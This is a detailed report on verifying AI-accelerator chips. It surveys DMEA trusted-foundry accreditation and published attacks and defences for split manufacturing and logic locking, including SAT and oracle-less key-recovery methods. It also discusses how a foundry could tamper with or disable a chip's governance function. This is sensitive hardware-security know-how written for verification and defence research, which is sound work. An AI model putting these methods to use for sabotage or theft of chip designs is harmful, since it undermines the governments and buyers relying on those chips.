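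Coleman's panel also found that the Trusted Foundry program mainly protects secrets. It keeps unauthorised people away from classified designs. However, it "assumes but does not verify" that ordinary commercial practice prevents tampering with the chips. Its controls on people also suit older plants better. In a modern plant, machines carry the wafers between tools, so the panel expected more controls on people there to cost a lot and add little.

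Most surprisingly, the panel judged that the Pentagon had been guarding the wrong stages. It considered masks and wafers at a leading-edge plant the hardest part of the process to tamper with unnoticed, and design, packaging, testing and configuration much easier. Rekhi and colleagues similarly ranked the designer as a greater threat than the manufacturer. In the TalTech experiment, researchers quickly added working Trojans to a layout, but they did not have to get the altered file past a foundry's internal controls, so their result may not contradict the panel's judgement. But those controls would not reassure a verifier who suspects the foundry's managers, or the government that can give them orders.

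Microsoft led a Pentagon pilot of measured assurance. Teams from BAE and Raytheon designed three chips, including a processor for use in space. Intel made two and GlobalFoundries made the third. By August 2023 both design teams and both foundries had delivered the data the government asked for, almost all of which they already collected. The review of the design data found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities, which suggests the method can find real problems. Analysis of the manufacturing data was still in progress, so the pilot had not yet shown whether factory records would reveal tampering.

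Getting permission to read the data was harder than collecting them. Some makers of design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could see their programs' output, and owners of ready-made circuit blocks released files only to named individuals. The GPS program fared worse. It required suppliers to hand over all their design information, but confidentiality agreements and data rights kept important blocks out of the files, which limited the government's ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently.

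The accredited suppliers and their allies replied that the two approaches complement each other. Chesebrough, who worked for DMEA's outreach contractor, argued in 2022 that zero trust was necessary for computer networks but that hardware supply chains are different because they involve many more people and places. He thought its principles could be added to the protections of an accredited supplier. NDIA made a similar case a year later, describing accreditation as preventive security before and during manufacture. The argument has some merit, since a guarded plant may prevent tampering that a data check could reveal only afterward, and process data cannot keep a classified design secret.

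Coleman's panel also called the choice a false dichotomy and recommended using both methods, but it disagreed with the suppliers about what accreditation provides. The suppliers claimed in their slides that trusted sources prevent tampering. The panel valued accreditation chiefly for secrecy and said that the Trusted Foundry by itself offers no assurance beyond that. This disagreement matters more here than the shared conclusion because a verifier of AI accelerators cares about tampering.

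Policy has since moved towards a mixture of methods. Instruction 5200.50, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), lets the department's components use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or other risk-based methods that their heads approve, depending on what is available and suitable. It still requires them to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when possible. The evidence used for evidence-based assurance can include test results, a chip's security features, the handling of circuit blocks from other companies and the supplier's accreditation.

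### The position in late 2026

No plant that makes leading AI accelerators appears to hold DMEA accreditation. Nvidia's B200 is made on a TSMC process several generations beyond 12 nanometres, and in August 2023 Coleman found no plan to accredit anything finer than 12 nanometres. A chart that NDIA presented in October 2024 still showed 10, 7 and 5 nanometres outside the accredited suppliers' range. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* names only Malta and Burlington as the company's accredited plants. TSMC's plants in Taiwan could not get a US facility clearance because they are outside the United States. Its Arizona plant might qualify under an agreement like the one GlobalFoundries signed, but there is no public sign of that. A verifier can look up any plant in DMEA's published list of accredited suppliers.

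Intel is the company most likely to change this. A Pentagon project called RAMP-C, which ended in July 2026, helped commercial and defence customers prepare designs for Intel's 18A process, one of the most advanced in the United States. James (2026), in *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, reported that Nvidia was among the companies paid to run test chips. DIGITIMES (2026), in *英特爾完成RAMP-C關鍵里程碑 18A製程銜接美國安全晶片量產體系* ("Intel completes key RAMP-C milestone, linking 18A to US secure chip production"), reported that the project laid the groundwork for Secure Enclave, a government program for making sensitive chips.

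Some descriptions of this work misleadingly use the word "trusted", which here does not mean that DMEA has accredited the plant. *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026) states that the work aims to expand "trusted" domestic manufacturing, and Intel places RAMP-C in a program called Trusted & Assured Microelectronics. DMEA says it has accredited IBM to provide security services for an unnamed advanced chipmaker in the United States. That could be a step towards accrediting a more advanced plant, but the accreditation covers only IBM's services.

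It is also unclear whether Intel's plants will make leading accelerators. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive announced the first outside customer for 18A on 18 November 2026 without naming it. A test chip from Nvidia does not mean that the company has decided to move its main products to Intel.

### What accreditation would tell an outsider

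If DMEA accredited a plant for AI accelerators and the chips went through the Trusted flow, the records would be most useful for showing that a packaged chip came from a particular production run. The custody logs would show who held the wafers and when, and an attacker would have to falsify the logs or work with the people who keep them. But the logs would stop at delivery to the customer, because none of the nine accredited services covers building servers or carrying them to a data centre.

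The records would reveal much less about the circuits. DMEA can vet a design house without establishing that its layout implements the RTL code that the designer published, and it can vet a foundry without comparing any finished chip with the layout. Coleman admits that it is "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared staff have not subverted production. Accreditation also has no measured error rate, whereas researchers testing an inspection method can hide known changes in a chip and count the false negatives.

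Outsiders can read the names of the suppliers and the services they offer, but not the audit findings or custody logs for a particular batch. Even the GAO report behind Mak's testimony was for official use only, and she could not tell Congress in public what the alternatives to IBM's plants were. Secrecy is one of the program's purposes, since trusted sources are supposed to protect chips from unauthorised people who want to reverse engineer them or look for weaknesses. A foreign inspector would be trying to do the same.

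The accreditor's identity is an even bigger problem for a rival state. The Pentagon runs the program, and the NSA, which already faces suspicion over Dual_EC_DRBG, helped to found it. The US government treats a security clearance as a reason to trust an employee, but China may see it as proof that the employee would follow secret orders from Washington. The better the program keeps everyone else out, the more easily the US government could hide a change it made to a chip.

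The records could still be useful to other verifiers. The US government could use them if it worried that a chip company, or a foreign agent inside one, might disable a governance function. A close ally might accept them if it already relies on American weapons that contain chips from the same suppliers. A private buyer abroad would get some protection against criminals and careless subcontractors, but not against the US government.

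### What a jointly run version would need

Rival states could not simply share the existing system, because a clearance reflects one government's judgement of whom it trusts. A joint scheme could require people from both sides to be present wherever a worker can alter the layout file, the masks or the chips, so that nobody could tamper without the two sides colluding. According to Coleman, the Trusted Foundry showed for many years that independent assessors can work alongside a commercial supplier, which gives such a scheme some precedent. But those assessors served a single government, and a foundry would probably be more reluctant to admit inspectors from a country whose chipmakers compete with it.

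The states would have to agree on what the inspectors check, and publish it. Coleman's panel thought it impossible to standardise the foundries' confidential manufacturing methods, but thought governments could standardise the questions that assessors use a plant's data to answer. For an accelerator, it would be useful to ask whether the mask maker received the same file that the inspectors approved, which they could check by comparing hashes. A record of wafer movements would not catch a Trojan that somebody added to the layout before the masks were made.

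The agreement would need to include access to the design files from the start. The Pentagon paid for its GPS chips, wrote the contracts and had cleared staff, and it still received incomplete designs. Inspectors from a rival state would probably receive less. The owners of circuit blocks and design software would have to consent before design work begins, because a single refusal later could leave inspectors without the design for part of the chip.

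The inspectors could not rely on the foundry's data alone, because measured assurance works only if plants hand over honest records, and a plant that helped insert a Trojan could also falsify its logs. The inspectors would need some instruments under their own control and the right to pick finished chips and compare them with the approved layout. The most demanding level of checking that Coleman's panel sketched for the Pentagon also includes a government laboratory physically examining finished devices, which suggests that even a buyer that trusts its suppliers might want to look inside chips that are important enough.

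Estimates of the cost of adding classified handling to a commercial plant range from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel did not find them credible without further analysis. A joint scheme might save money by not needing classified rooms, but it would have to pay for two sets of inspectors and for protecting the foundry's secrets from both.

Getting the foundries to cooperate may be harder than paying them. Governments account for about 2% of chip demand, according to industry figures cited by NDIA, and the National Academies reported in 2024 that leading chip firms do not seek the Pentagon's business and sometimes avoid it. States would have much more influence if they agreed to admit only jointly inspected accelerators to their data centres, because they could close off a large part of the market for the foundries' most profitable products.

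## Attack studies of split manufacturing

Researchers had already spent years attacking split manufacturing when the Potomac Institute recommended it to the Pentagon. In this method, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a trusted plant adds the upper wiring, so the untrusted foundry never sees the whole circuit.

Split manufacturing relies on wiring getting coarser towards the top of a chip. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) gives the example of a 45-nanometre process in which the wires repeat every 130 nanometres in the lowest layer and every 1,600 in the tenth. An old plant can therefore make the upper layers of a chip whose lower layers are too fine for it. The foundry that makes the lower layers ships the unfinished wafers to this plant, which adds the rest. In another version, the two plants make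 separate wafers and a third company aligns and joins them. In both versions, the thin wafers may crack in transit.

Engineers number a chip's wiring layers from the bottom, starting with M1. If they split the chip after M3, the foundry sees the gates and three layers of wiring, but not the connections in M4 and above. A lower split hides more of the wiring, but the trusted plant then has to make finer wires, which is more expensive.

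### IARPA's program and its test chips

The chip industry proposed split manufacturing in the early 2000s to raise yields by finishing only the wafers that had come out well. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took it up for security and announced its Trusted Integrated Chips program in the summer of 2011. Semiconductor Digest (2013) reported that the government had mothballed its own chip plant at Fort Meade and had found that the trusted foundries could not supply everything it needed.

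*Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), a briefing for potential bidders, set out IARPA's plan. A foreign foundry would use 15 to 25 masks to make the transistors and perhaps a layer or two of metal. A secure American plant would then finish the chip with one to eight more masks. Sandia National Laboratories would coordinate the designs, and the work would move from 130-nanometre to 22-nanometre chips over four years. IARPA wanted "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

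Splitting was supposed to keep the foundry from learning what the chip was for and ensure that any malicious circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered". Extra transistors do nothing unless wires reach them, and the trusted plant would not supply those wires. This defence works only if the split is very low. In an ordinary layout, the standard cells in a row share power lines in the lowest metal layer, so a gate added in an empty space gets power along with its neighbours. A foundry that also makes the next two metal layers, M2 and M3, can connect the gate to those neighbours.

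Polla's slides describe a stricter version, in which the foundry makes only a regular array of generic devices and the upper wiring determines what they do. The foundry would then supply "raw material", whose regular pattern makes it easier to inspect. According to the slides, however, such arrays significantly compromise design quality.

Several teams have built working split chips, which shows that two plants can make one chip between them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing*, list a 32-bit multiplier, an encryption circuit, memories and a reprogrammable chip with 1.3 million transistors. They report a fault rate of about zero and a performance loss of 5%. Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2022), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, write that researchers have demonstrated splitting in processes as fine as 28 nanometres, but that people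 in the industry still doubt whether it is practical and affordable. To study whether the foundry could work out the missing wires, researchers have mostly used layout files instead of manufactured chips.

### Guessing the missing wires

Long wires slow a chip down and waste power, so layout software puts connected gates close together. In a proximity attack, an attacker in the foundry exploits this by assuming that wire ends that lie close together should be connected. The studies normally assume that the attacker has the lower part of the layout and the cell library, but does not know what the circuit does and cannot get a working chip.

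Rajendran and colleagues demonstrated the attack on C17, a tiny benchmark circuit. Four of its input signals arrive at the edge of the chip and travel through the hidden upper layers to a block of gates. The foundry can see the four inputs and the four points where wires enter the block, here labelled P to S, but not the wires between them. The table gives the straight-line distances, calculated from the coordinates in their paper.

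| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point P | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Point Q | 9.1 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Point R | 1.4 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Point S | 2.2 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

There are 24 ways to pair the inputs with the points. The attacker joins each point to its nearest input, P to 1, Q to 2, R to 3 and S to 4, and gets all four right.

Distance alone sometimes can't identify the right connection. Input 4 also feeds a second block, at a point equally far from inputs 4 and 5. The attacker can rule out input 5 for that point because input 5 has a much closer connection point in the same block, and layout software usually brings a signal into a block once and branches it inside. The attacker can also rule out any connection that would send a gate's output back to its own input without passing through a storage element, because designers rarely build such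 loops.

Rajendran and colleagues ran the attack on nine circuits from ISCAS-85, a standard set of small benchmarks. It restored 96% of the missing connections on average, and all of them in C17. In most cases, fewer than 6% of the output bits of the rebuilt circuit differed from those of the original.

The attack is weaker than the 96% figure suggests. The team had divided each circuit into two blocks, and only the wires between the blocks and to the edge of the chip were missing. Many real designs are "flattened", meaning the software places all the gates together without keeping blocks apart, which leaves far more missing connections and fewer clues. When Wang and colleagues tried a nearest-neighbour attack on flattened circuits, it restored only 24% of the connections.

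One weakness of this attack is that it chooses connections one at a time. Suppose one gate input is 1 unit from output X and 2 units from output Y, while another is 2 units from X and 10 from Y, and each output can drive only one gate. If the attacker connects the first input to X because it is nearest, the second must go to Y, and the wires total 11 units. Swapping the two connections reduces the total to 4 units, which is much closer to what layout software would produce.

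Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing all the connections together. They treated the chip as a network of pipes leading from gate outputs to gate inputs and minimised

Σ w(i,j) × x(i,j),

where w(i,j) is the distance between output i and input j, and x(i,j) is the flow between them. Each input must receive a flow equal to its electrical load, and no output may supply more than its gate can drive. The attack also discards pairs whose loose wires point away from each other and pairs that would make a signal arrive too late. If the answer contains a forbidden loop, the program removes the longest guessed wire and solves the problem again.

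This network-flow attack restored about 68% of the connections in the flattened circuits, nearly triple the earlier score, and every connection in two of them. But a few wrong connections can make a circuit malfunction. On random inputs, the rebuilt circuits had an average error rate of just under 50%, compared with about 90% for the nearest-neighbour attack.

Li, Patnaik and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Analysis for Split-Manufactured Layouts With Routing Perturbation*, trained a neural network to predict the missing connections. They trained it on layouts whose full wiring they knew and tested it on different circuits. For each loose end leading to gate inputs, the network scored up to 31 possible sources and picked the highest. The scores were based on measurements such as distance and electrical load, and on images of the surrounding wiring at three scales.

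Li and colleagues scored the attacks by the share of gate inputs they reconnected correctly. On the same benchmarks, the neural network scored 1.21 times as high as the network-flow attack when the split came after M1, and 1.12 times as high when it came after M3. It also took less than 1% of the running time. These ratios don't show how much of a circuit the attacker recovers. The network-flow attack does worst when the split is low, so the neural network's score after M1 may still be poor despite being about a fifth higher.

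The results for higher splits are easier to interpret. The neural network restored about 61% of the connections in six larger circuits split after M6. In a crowded circuit split after M8, it restored 40%, while the network-flow attack restored 29%. Li and colleagues also made the first attack on layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Scores tended to be lower than at 45 nanometres, although some of the larger circuits scored higher. A real foundry would have plenty of training data, because it makes complete chips for other customers, designed with much the same software.

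None of these attacks comes close to rebuilding an AI accelerator. The larger benchmarks have tens of thousands of gates, while an accelerator has billions of transistors. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier machine-learning attack on industrial designs that left hundreds or even thousands of candidates for each broken wire when the split came after M4. But a saboteur doesn't need the whole circuit to disable a governance function. Identifying one gate and its neighbours may be enough, and the main studies did not measure how often an attacker could do that.

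### Defences and what they cost

The obvious defence is to make distance misleading. In the C17 example, the designer could swap the positions of inputs 1 and 2, so that the attacker would join both to the wrong points. But the total length of the four wires would grow from 4.4 units to 20.1, and the layout software is designed to keep wires short. Rajendran and colleagues chose the swaps that would corrupt the most outputs. The attack still restored 87% of the connections, but 42% of the rebuilt circuits' output bits were wrong.

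Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, proposed a way to measure the clue itself, so that a designer would not have to test a layout against every known attack. They borrowed a quantity called mutual information:

I(X;D) = H(X) − H(X|D).

X indicates whether two gates are connected, and D is the distance between them. H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the connection, and H(X|D) is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance. If connected gates are no closer together than unconnected ones, H(X|D) equals H(X) and the attacker learns nothing from the distance. Placing every gate at random nearly achieves this, but the team found that it could increase overheads such as wire length and power by up to 600%.

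The lower-overhead methods either keep connected gates in separate clusters or group gates of the same type. They cut the network-flow attack's success by a factor of 5.27 when the split came after M1, but only 1.73 after M3, probably because the lower wires point towards their destinations even when the gates have moved.

Wang and colleagues moved fewer gates, concentrating on places where a wrong guess would cause many errors. Li and colleagues kept the gates in place and blocked randomly chosen routes in the lower layers, which pushed more wires into the hidden layers. The randomness was meant to stop a neural network from learning the defence.

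Designers can also lift selected wires into the upper layers. Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013), did this to defend against an attacker who already has the complete netlist and wants to put a Trojan in a particular place. They lifted enough wires that each gate looked the same as at least k − 1 others, so the attacker could not tell which of them was the target.

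| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping connection points (Rajendran and colleagues) | Restores 87% of connections, but 42% of output bits are wrong | 25% loss of performance, according to Wang and colleagues |
| Moving selected gates (Wang and colleagues) | Error rate of the rebuilt circuit rises from under 50% to over 80% | 3.2% more wire, about 0.3% more delay and power |
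| Blocking lower routes (Li and colleagues) | Restores about 38% of connections instead of 61% | 3.3% more power, 3.2% more delay |
| Lifting wires to make gates look alike (Imeson and colleagues) | Has at least k candidates for each target | About 200% more delay, according to Sengupta and colleagues |

Another option is to stack dies, the pieces of silicon that hold circuits. The designer divides the circuit between two dies from different foundries and has a trusted plant connect them, so neither foundry sees how its part joins the other. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach assumes that splitting is secure. An attacker might infer the connections between the dies, just as one can infer missing wires.

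NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper by a government and industry group advising the Pentagon, reviewed split manufacturing and other techniques. The group was cautious about relying on any of them to keep secrets, and advised that an accredited trusted foundry must make any chip whose logic has to stay confidential. It suggested dividing a design into several chips so that only the one with the secret logic would need such a foundry.

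### The scheme with a security proof

Most of these defences have been shown to withstand only the attacks tried so far. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* instead offers a proof of security. Its scheme borrows from logic locking, in which a chip works correctly only with the right secret key, and uses the upper wiring to supply that key.

The designer inserts extra gates, called locking gates, into the circuit. An XOR gate, for example, passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. Each key bit comes from a small cell whose output is fixed at 0 or 1. The software places these cells at random, and the wires from them to the locking gates run entirely through the upper layers. The foundry can see the locking gates and the fixed-output cells, but not which cell feeds which gate.

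An attacker with no information about a k-bit key has a (1/2)^k chance of guessing it. For the 80-bit key the team used, that is about one in 10^24. In the team's tests, the network-flow attack got 49% of the key bits right, no better than random guessing. The scheme added about 4% to the area of the larger benchmark circuits and about 5% to their power use, without slowing them down.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

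- The finishing plant and the chip's user are honest, and the attacker has no working chip with which to test guesses.
- The key is random, and nobody leaks it.
- The attacker uses the clues that Wang and colleagues identified, such as distance, the direction of loose wires and electrical load. The paper argues that none of them applies to the key wires and that designers could extend the scheme if somebody found a new clue.
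- The foundry doesn't alter the masks to disable the locking gates. The paper treats this as a separate problem that affects every such scheme.

Because of the third assumption, the proof covers only a known list of clues, not everything a foundry might notice in a layout. When the team tried a lower-overhead version with only two constant cells, the attack traced slightly more of the key wires, and the team acknowledged that the layout might still contain some hints.

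The proof also concerns exact recovery of the circuit. In the cheaper version, with a split after M8, the attacker's copy differed from the original in only 6.2% of its output bits. That copy would be useless to someone who wanted to sell it, but a saboteur might learn a great deal from it.

In a version that needs no splitting, the foundry makes the whole chip, and a trusted packaging plant sets the key by connecting 80 of the chip's contacts to 0 or 1. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* estimates that a packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million, compared with well over $1 billion for a plant that can add upper wiring. Its test on the layout of a small Arm processor found no loss of speed.

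If a chip's design is published, though, the key would not stay secret for long. The proof assumes that the attacker has no working chip, but anyone with the public netlist can simulate one and test possible keys against it. Often an attacker could find key bits just by comparing the netlist with the layout. If the netlist has a plain wire where the layout has an XOR gate, the key bit must be 0.

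### When the design is public

The same problem affects split manufacturing in general. If the maker of an AI accelerator publishes the netlist of its governance function, the foundry can match the gates in its half of the layout with those in the netlist and look up the missing wires without a proximity attack. If the maker publishes only the RTL, the foundry would first have to reconstruct a similar netlist, but it would still know what it was looking for.

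Splitting also does not prevent gate swaps like those that Dorschel and colleagues made in the Ibex processor. A foundry that makes only the transistors and lowest wiring could still make such swaps, and an honest finishing plant would then connect the altered gates as the design required.

Imeson and colleagues' defence is the only one tested so far that was designed to stop an attacker who knows the netlist. If 50 gates look alike and one of them decides whether a licence is valid, a saboteur who alters one at random has a 2% chance of picking the right one. Altering all 50 would probably make the chip fail its tests. Tripling the delay would make the defence unacceptable in an accelerator, but it might still be practical in a small governance chip.

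Even then, a verifier would receive no evidence about the finished chip. Split manufacturing is meant to prevent tampering, and the chip's paperwork would be the same whether or not it had worked. IARPA seems to have understood this, since Polla's briefing listed new ways to check for malicious circuits as a separate area of research. The verifier would still have to inspect the chip or rely on someone who had.

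It would also have to trust the finishing plant. That suits the US intelligence agencies, which planned to use a secure plant in the United States, but not China or any buyer that suspects the US government, because the finishing plant controls the long wires between blocks. These include many of the wires that carry measurements into a governance block and commands out of it, which are also the weak point in Caliptra.

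### If two rival states each made half

Two rival states could split the work between them instead of choosing a trusted plant. A foundry in one state would make the transistors and lower wiring of a published design, and a plant in the other would add the rest. Neither could make every possible change alone, but each could still do serious damage.

The foundry could swap gates, change the doping of transistors, or add a Trojan that uses only the lower wiring. Its rival would at least have a good opportunity to check, because the wafers arrive before the upper layers are added and so have fewer layers to strip away than a finished chip. It could compare a random sample with the agreed layout, but it would need the foundry to share that confidential layout.

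The finishing plant could cut or reroute wires, for instance by permanently connecting the "licence valid" signal to the power supply, which takes no extra transistors. Tests by the other state should reveal an always-on change like this. A hidden trigger would be harder to build from wires alone, but designers often leave spare gates on a chip for late repairs, and the plant could connect those. The foundry's state would therefore want to inspect finished chips. It would have the easier job in one respect, because the highest wires are more than ten times as widely spaced as the lowest.

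The finishing plant could also report good wafers as broken, finish them with the governance function disconnected, and secretly use the resulting accelerators. To prevent this, the two states would have to count every wafer that crossed the border and jointly destroy the rejects. A high reject rate would be hard to interpret, because split manufacturing adds new causes of genuine defects.

Splitting a chip's manufacture between two states gives weaker protection than the duplicate governance processors that Aarne and Petrie described, because a change to either half can be enough to compromise the chip. Each state would still have to inspect the other's work, and the main benefit of splitting would be earlier access to the wafers.

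The regular arrays in Polla's briefing might offer more. One state could make wafers of identical generic cells. A second state could then randomly choose which cells would serve as which gates, add the wiring, and disclose the arrangement so that the first could check it. When making the wafers, the first state would know the published design but not where any part of it would end up, so it could not aim a change at a particular gate. The second state could inspect the wafers by comparing the cells with one another. This would lose too much speed and density for an accelerator, but perhaps not for a separate governance chip. The idea is untested, and the first state would still have to examine the finished wiring.

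## Attack studies of logic locking

The split-manufacturing scheme with a security proof hid its locking key in the upper wiring. Logic locking is also meant to keep a design secret when an untrusted foundry makes the whole chip. The designer gives the foundry the locked layout without the key, and usually stores the key in memory on the finished chip. *Locking-Enabled Security Analysis of Cryptographic Circuits* (2024) traces the technique to a 2008 framework, EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits"), which was meant to stop foundries from copying designs or selling extra chips.

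### A small locked circuit

In a two-gate example circuit, an AND gate combines inputs A and B, and an OR gate combines the result with input C, so the output Y is "(A and B) or C". To lock the circuit, the designer cuts the wire between the two gates and inserts an XOR gate whose other input is a key bit, K. The XOR gate inverts the signal only if K is 1, so the right key is 0.

| A | B | C | Y with the right key (K = 0) | Y with the wrong key (K = 1) |
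|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong key gives a wrong output whenever C is 0. When C is 1, the OR gate outputs 1 regardless of what the XOR gate sends it, which hides the error.

If designers used only XOR gates, every key bit would be 0, so they also use XNOR gates, which pass the signal unchanged when the key bit is 1. An attacker who can see the gates could still read the key from the gate types, so designers rerun the synthesis software to merge the key gates with the surrounding logic.

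Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a process in which the designer keeps the key. The layout house, the foundry and the assembly plant work without it, and the finished chips go back to the designer, who writes the key into permanent memory. Hensoldt Cyber, the German company that prepared their study, used this process for MiG-V, which they call the first fully logic-locked commercial processor. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) lists the usual assumptions about trust, which are that the designer and its software are honest, while the foundry, the test house and the chip's users may not be.

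### The SAT attack

An early attack, from 2012, recovered key bits one at a time with the software that engineers use to compute factory tests. Designers responded by placing key gates where they would mask one another. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) defeated this defence too, with an attack described in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*. The attack relies on a SAT solver, the kind of program that equivalence checkers use to find an input on which two circuits differ, or to prove that none exists.

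The attacker needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can recover from the layout, and a working chip, which anyone can buy once it is on sale. The attacker must also be able to set and read the storage elements around the locked gates, usually through the scan chains.

Suppose the designer adds a second XOR key gate to the small circuit, on the wire from C:

Y = ((A and B) xor K1) or (C xor K2).

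The right key is now 00, and the other three are wrong. An attacker who tries random inputs on a working chip and discards every key that predicts a different output may still be left with more than one key. *Logic Locking* (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019), a tutorial co-taught by the attack's first author, shows this with a similar circuit that has a two-bit key. The inputs 101, 011 and 111 rule out keys 01 and 11, but keys 00 and 10 both predict the correct output for all three, and the attacker can't tell whether some other input would separate them.

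The SAT attack makes the solver choose the input. The formula contains two copies of the locked circuit, L, which receive the same input X but different keys, and requires their outputs to differ:

L(X, K) ≠ L(X, K′).

Suppose the solver returns the input 000, on which keys 00 and 10 disagree. For this input, the locked circuit's output is "K1 or K2". The attacker applies 000 to the working chip and gets 0, which rules out key 10 and also happens to rule out 01 and 11, leaving only 00. The attacker adds this result to the formula and runs the solver again. This time it proves that no input can make two remaining keys disagree, so the attack ends. In a larger circuit several keys may survive, but they all make the circuit behave exactly like the original, so the attacker can use any of them.

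Subramanyan and his co-authors tested six locking proposals and found all of them vulnerable. They unlocked 418 of 441 circuits, or 95%. The most resistant circuit was a small one, c2670, although the test set included multipliers and an encryption circuit. Guin and Subramanyan explain that c2670 contained a large tree of AND gates with key bits at its inputs. Such a tree outputs 1 for very few inputs, so each output from the working chip eliminated very few keys, and designers soon began adding similar trees on purpose.

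### Locks that barely change the circuit

SARLock, published in 2016, flips the circuit's output only when the input matches the key in memory, and never when that key is correct. A SARLock version of the three-input circuit would have a three-bit key and seven wrong keys, each of which causes an error on one input. Every answer from the working chip would eliminate at most one wrong key, so the attacker might need seven answers. For a k-bit key, the worst case is 2^k − 1 answers, which makes the attack infeasible for a 64-bit key.

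However, a thief would hardly need the right key. With a 64-bit SARLock key, a wrong guess spoils the output for only one of the 2^64 possible values of the protected inputs. A stolen accelerator with that fault would probably still train AI models well. If a wrong key corrupts the output for a fraction ε of inputs, an attacker needs about 1/ε random tests to expose it, so making the attack slow also makes a wrong key nearly harmless. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) credits Zhou with a theoretical analysis of this conflict.

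Designers tried to get both properties by combining SARLock with older key gates that cause many errors. Two later attacks, AppSAT and Double DIP, found the key bits for the older gates, which gave the attacker a circuit that was wrong only on rare inputs.

The added trees are also easy to spot. If 32 independent signals are each 1 half the time, an AND of all of them is 1 about once in 4 billion inputs, and few ordinary wires are so heavily skewed toward one value. Attackers used this imbalance to find the output of Anti-SAT, another lock from 2016. With the right key that output is always 0, so they could fix it at 0 and remove the lock.

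Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), from 2017, was designed to make this removal useless. The designer alters the circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for certain inputs, then adds a unit that corrects those outputs when the right key is loaded. A thief who removes the unit is left with a faulty circuit. SFLL's developers made a demonstration chip in a 65-nanometre GlobalFoundries process. But the altered circuit has to recognise the chosen inputs, and those inputs reveal the key. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes how an attacker can search for traces of these inputs left by the synthesis software. By 2019, according to Knechtel and colleagues, two researchers had recovered SFLL keys from the netlist alone.

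Full-Lock was instead designed to make each of the solver's searches slow. Its circuits had withstood 15 days of attack, but Heule and Pileggi (2020) broke them in seconds by expressing the same problem differently for the solver. This is a reason to be wary of any lock whose main evidence of security is that an attack ran out of time.

In a count running to early 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues considered 70% of published locking schemes vulnerable to at least one attack, in some cases on theoretical grounds. They warn that many of the others had not been tested.

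### Attacks without a working chip

A chip for a weapon or a spy agency may never go on sale, so an attacker may have no chip to query. El Massad, Zhang and Garg (2017), in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*, recovered a significant fraction of key bits from the locked design alone, in tests on eight large benchmark circuits and two locking schemes.

*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks without a working chip now dominate the research. One such attack fixes a key bit at 0, runs synthesis again, and repeats with the bit at 1. A wrong value can make part of the circuit redundant, and the software then deletes that part, so the smaller result suggests the wrong value. Many of these attacks use machine learning. Some locks make the key choose between a real wire and a decoy, and a program called MuxLink learned to tell them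 apart with up to 100% accuracy. Another program, GNN-RE, identified what a block of gates does even when the block was locked. That would help a saboteur more than a thief, because a saboteur only has to find the right place to make a change.

An attacker can also target the stored key. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Defense-in-Depth*, point out that foundries own probes and microscopes for diagnosing faulty chips and should easily be able to use them to read a key. Protecting the memory alone is not enough, because the key also has to travel from the memory to the key gates. Sisejkovic and colleagues say that some physical method can always retrieve the key.

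A dishonest foundry might not need to probe the chip to get the key. According to *TAAL* (2019), it can add a Trojan that leaks the key after the designer has loaded it. The paper argues that this defeats any scheme that stores its key on the chip, even in tamper-proof memory. The foundry does not have to understand the rest of the design, because the Trojan only has to connect to the key inputs, which are easy to find.

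### New schemes in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals borrow more from cryptography. Karn and colleagues rewrite a circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, record the gates as a string of 0s and 1s, and encrypt the string with AES, a standard cipher. They then turn the encrypted string back into gates. The new circuit computes nonsense, and a second circuit corrects it:

correction = original output xor nonsense output.

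XORing the nonsense with the correction restores the original output. The key bits decide whether each of the two signals arrives unchanged or inverted. The team reports that the scheme did better than earlier locks against several attacks that do not use a working chip. But it looks weak against an attacker who has one, because by the paper's own equations a wrong key can only invert whole outputs. Such an attacker could correct the key for the circuits tested after trying a single input.

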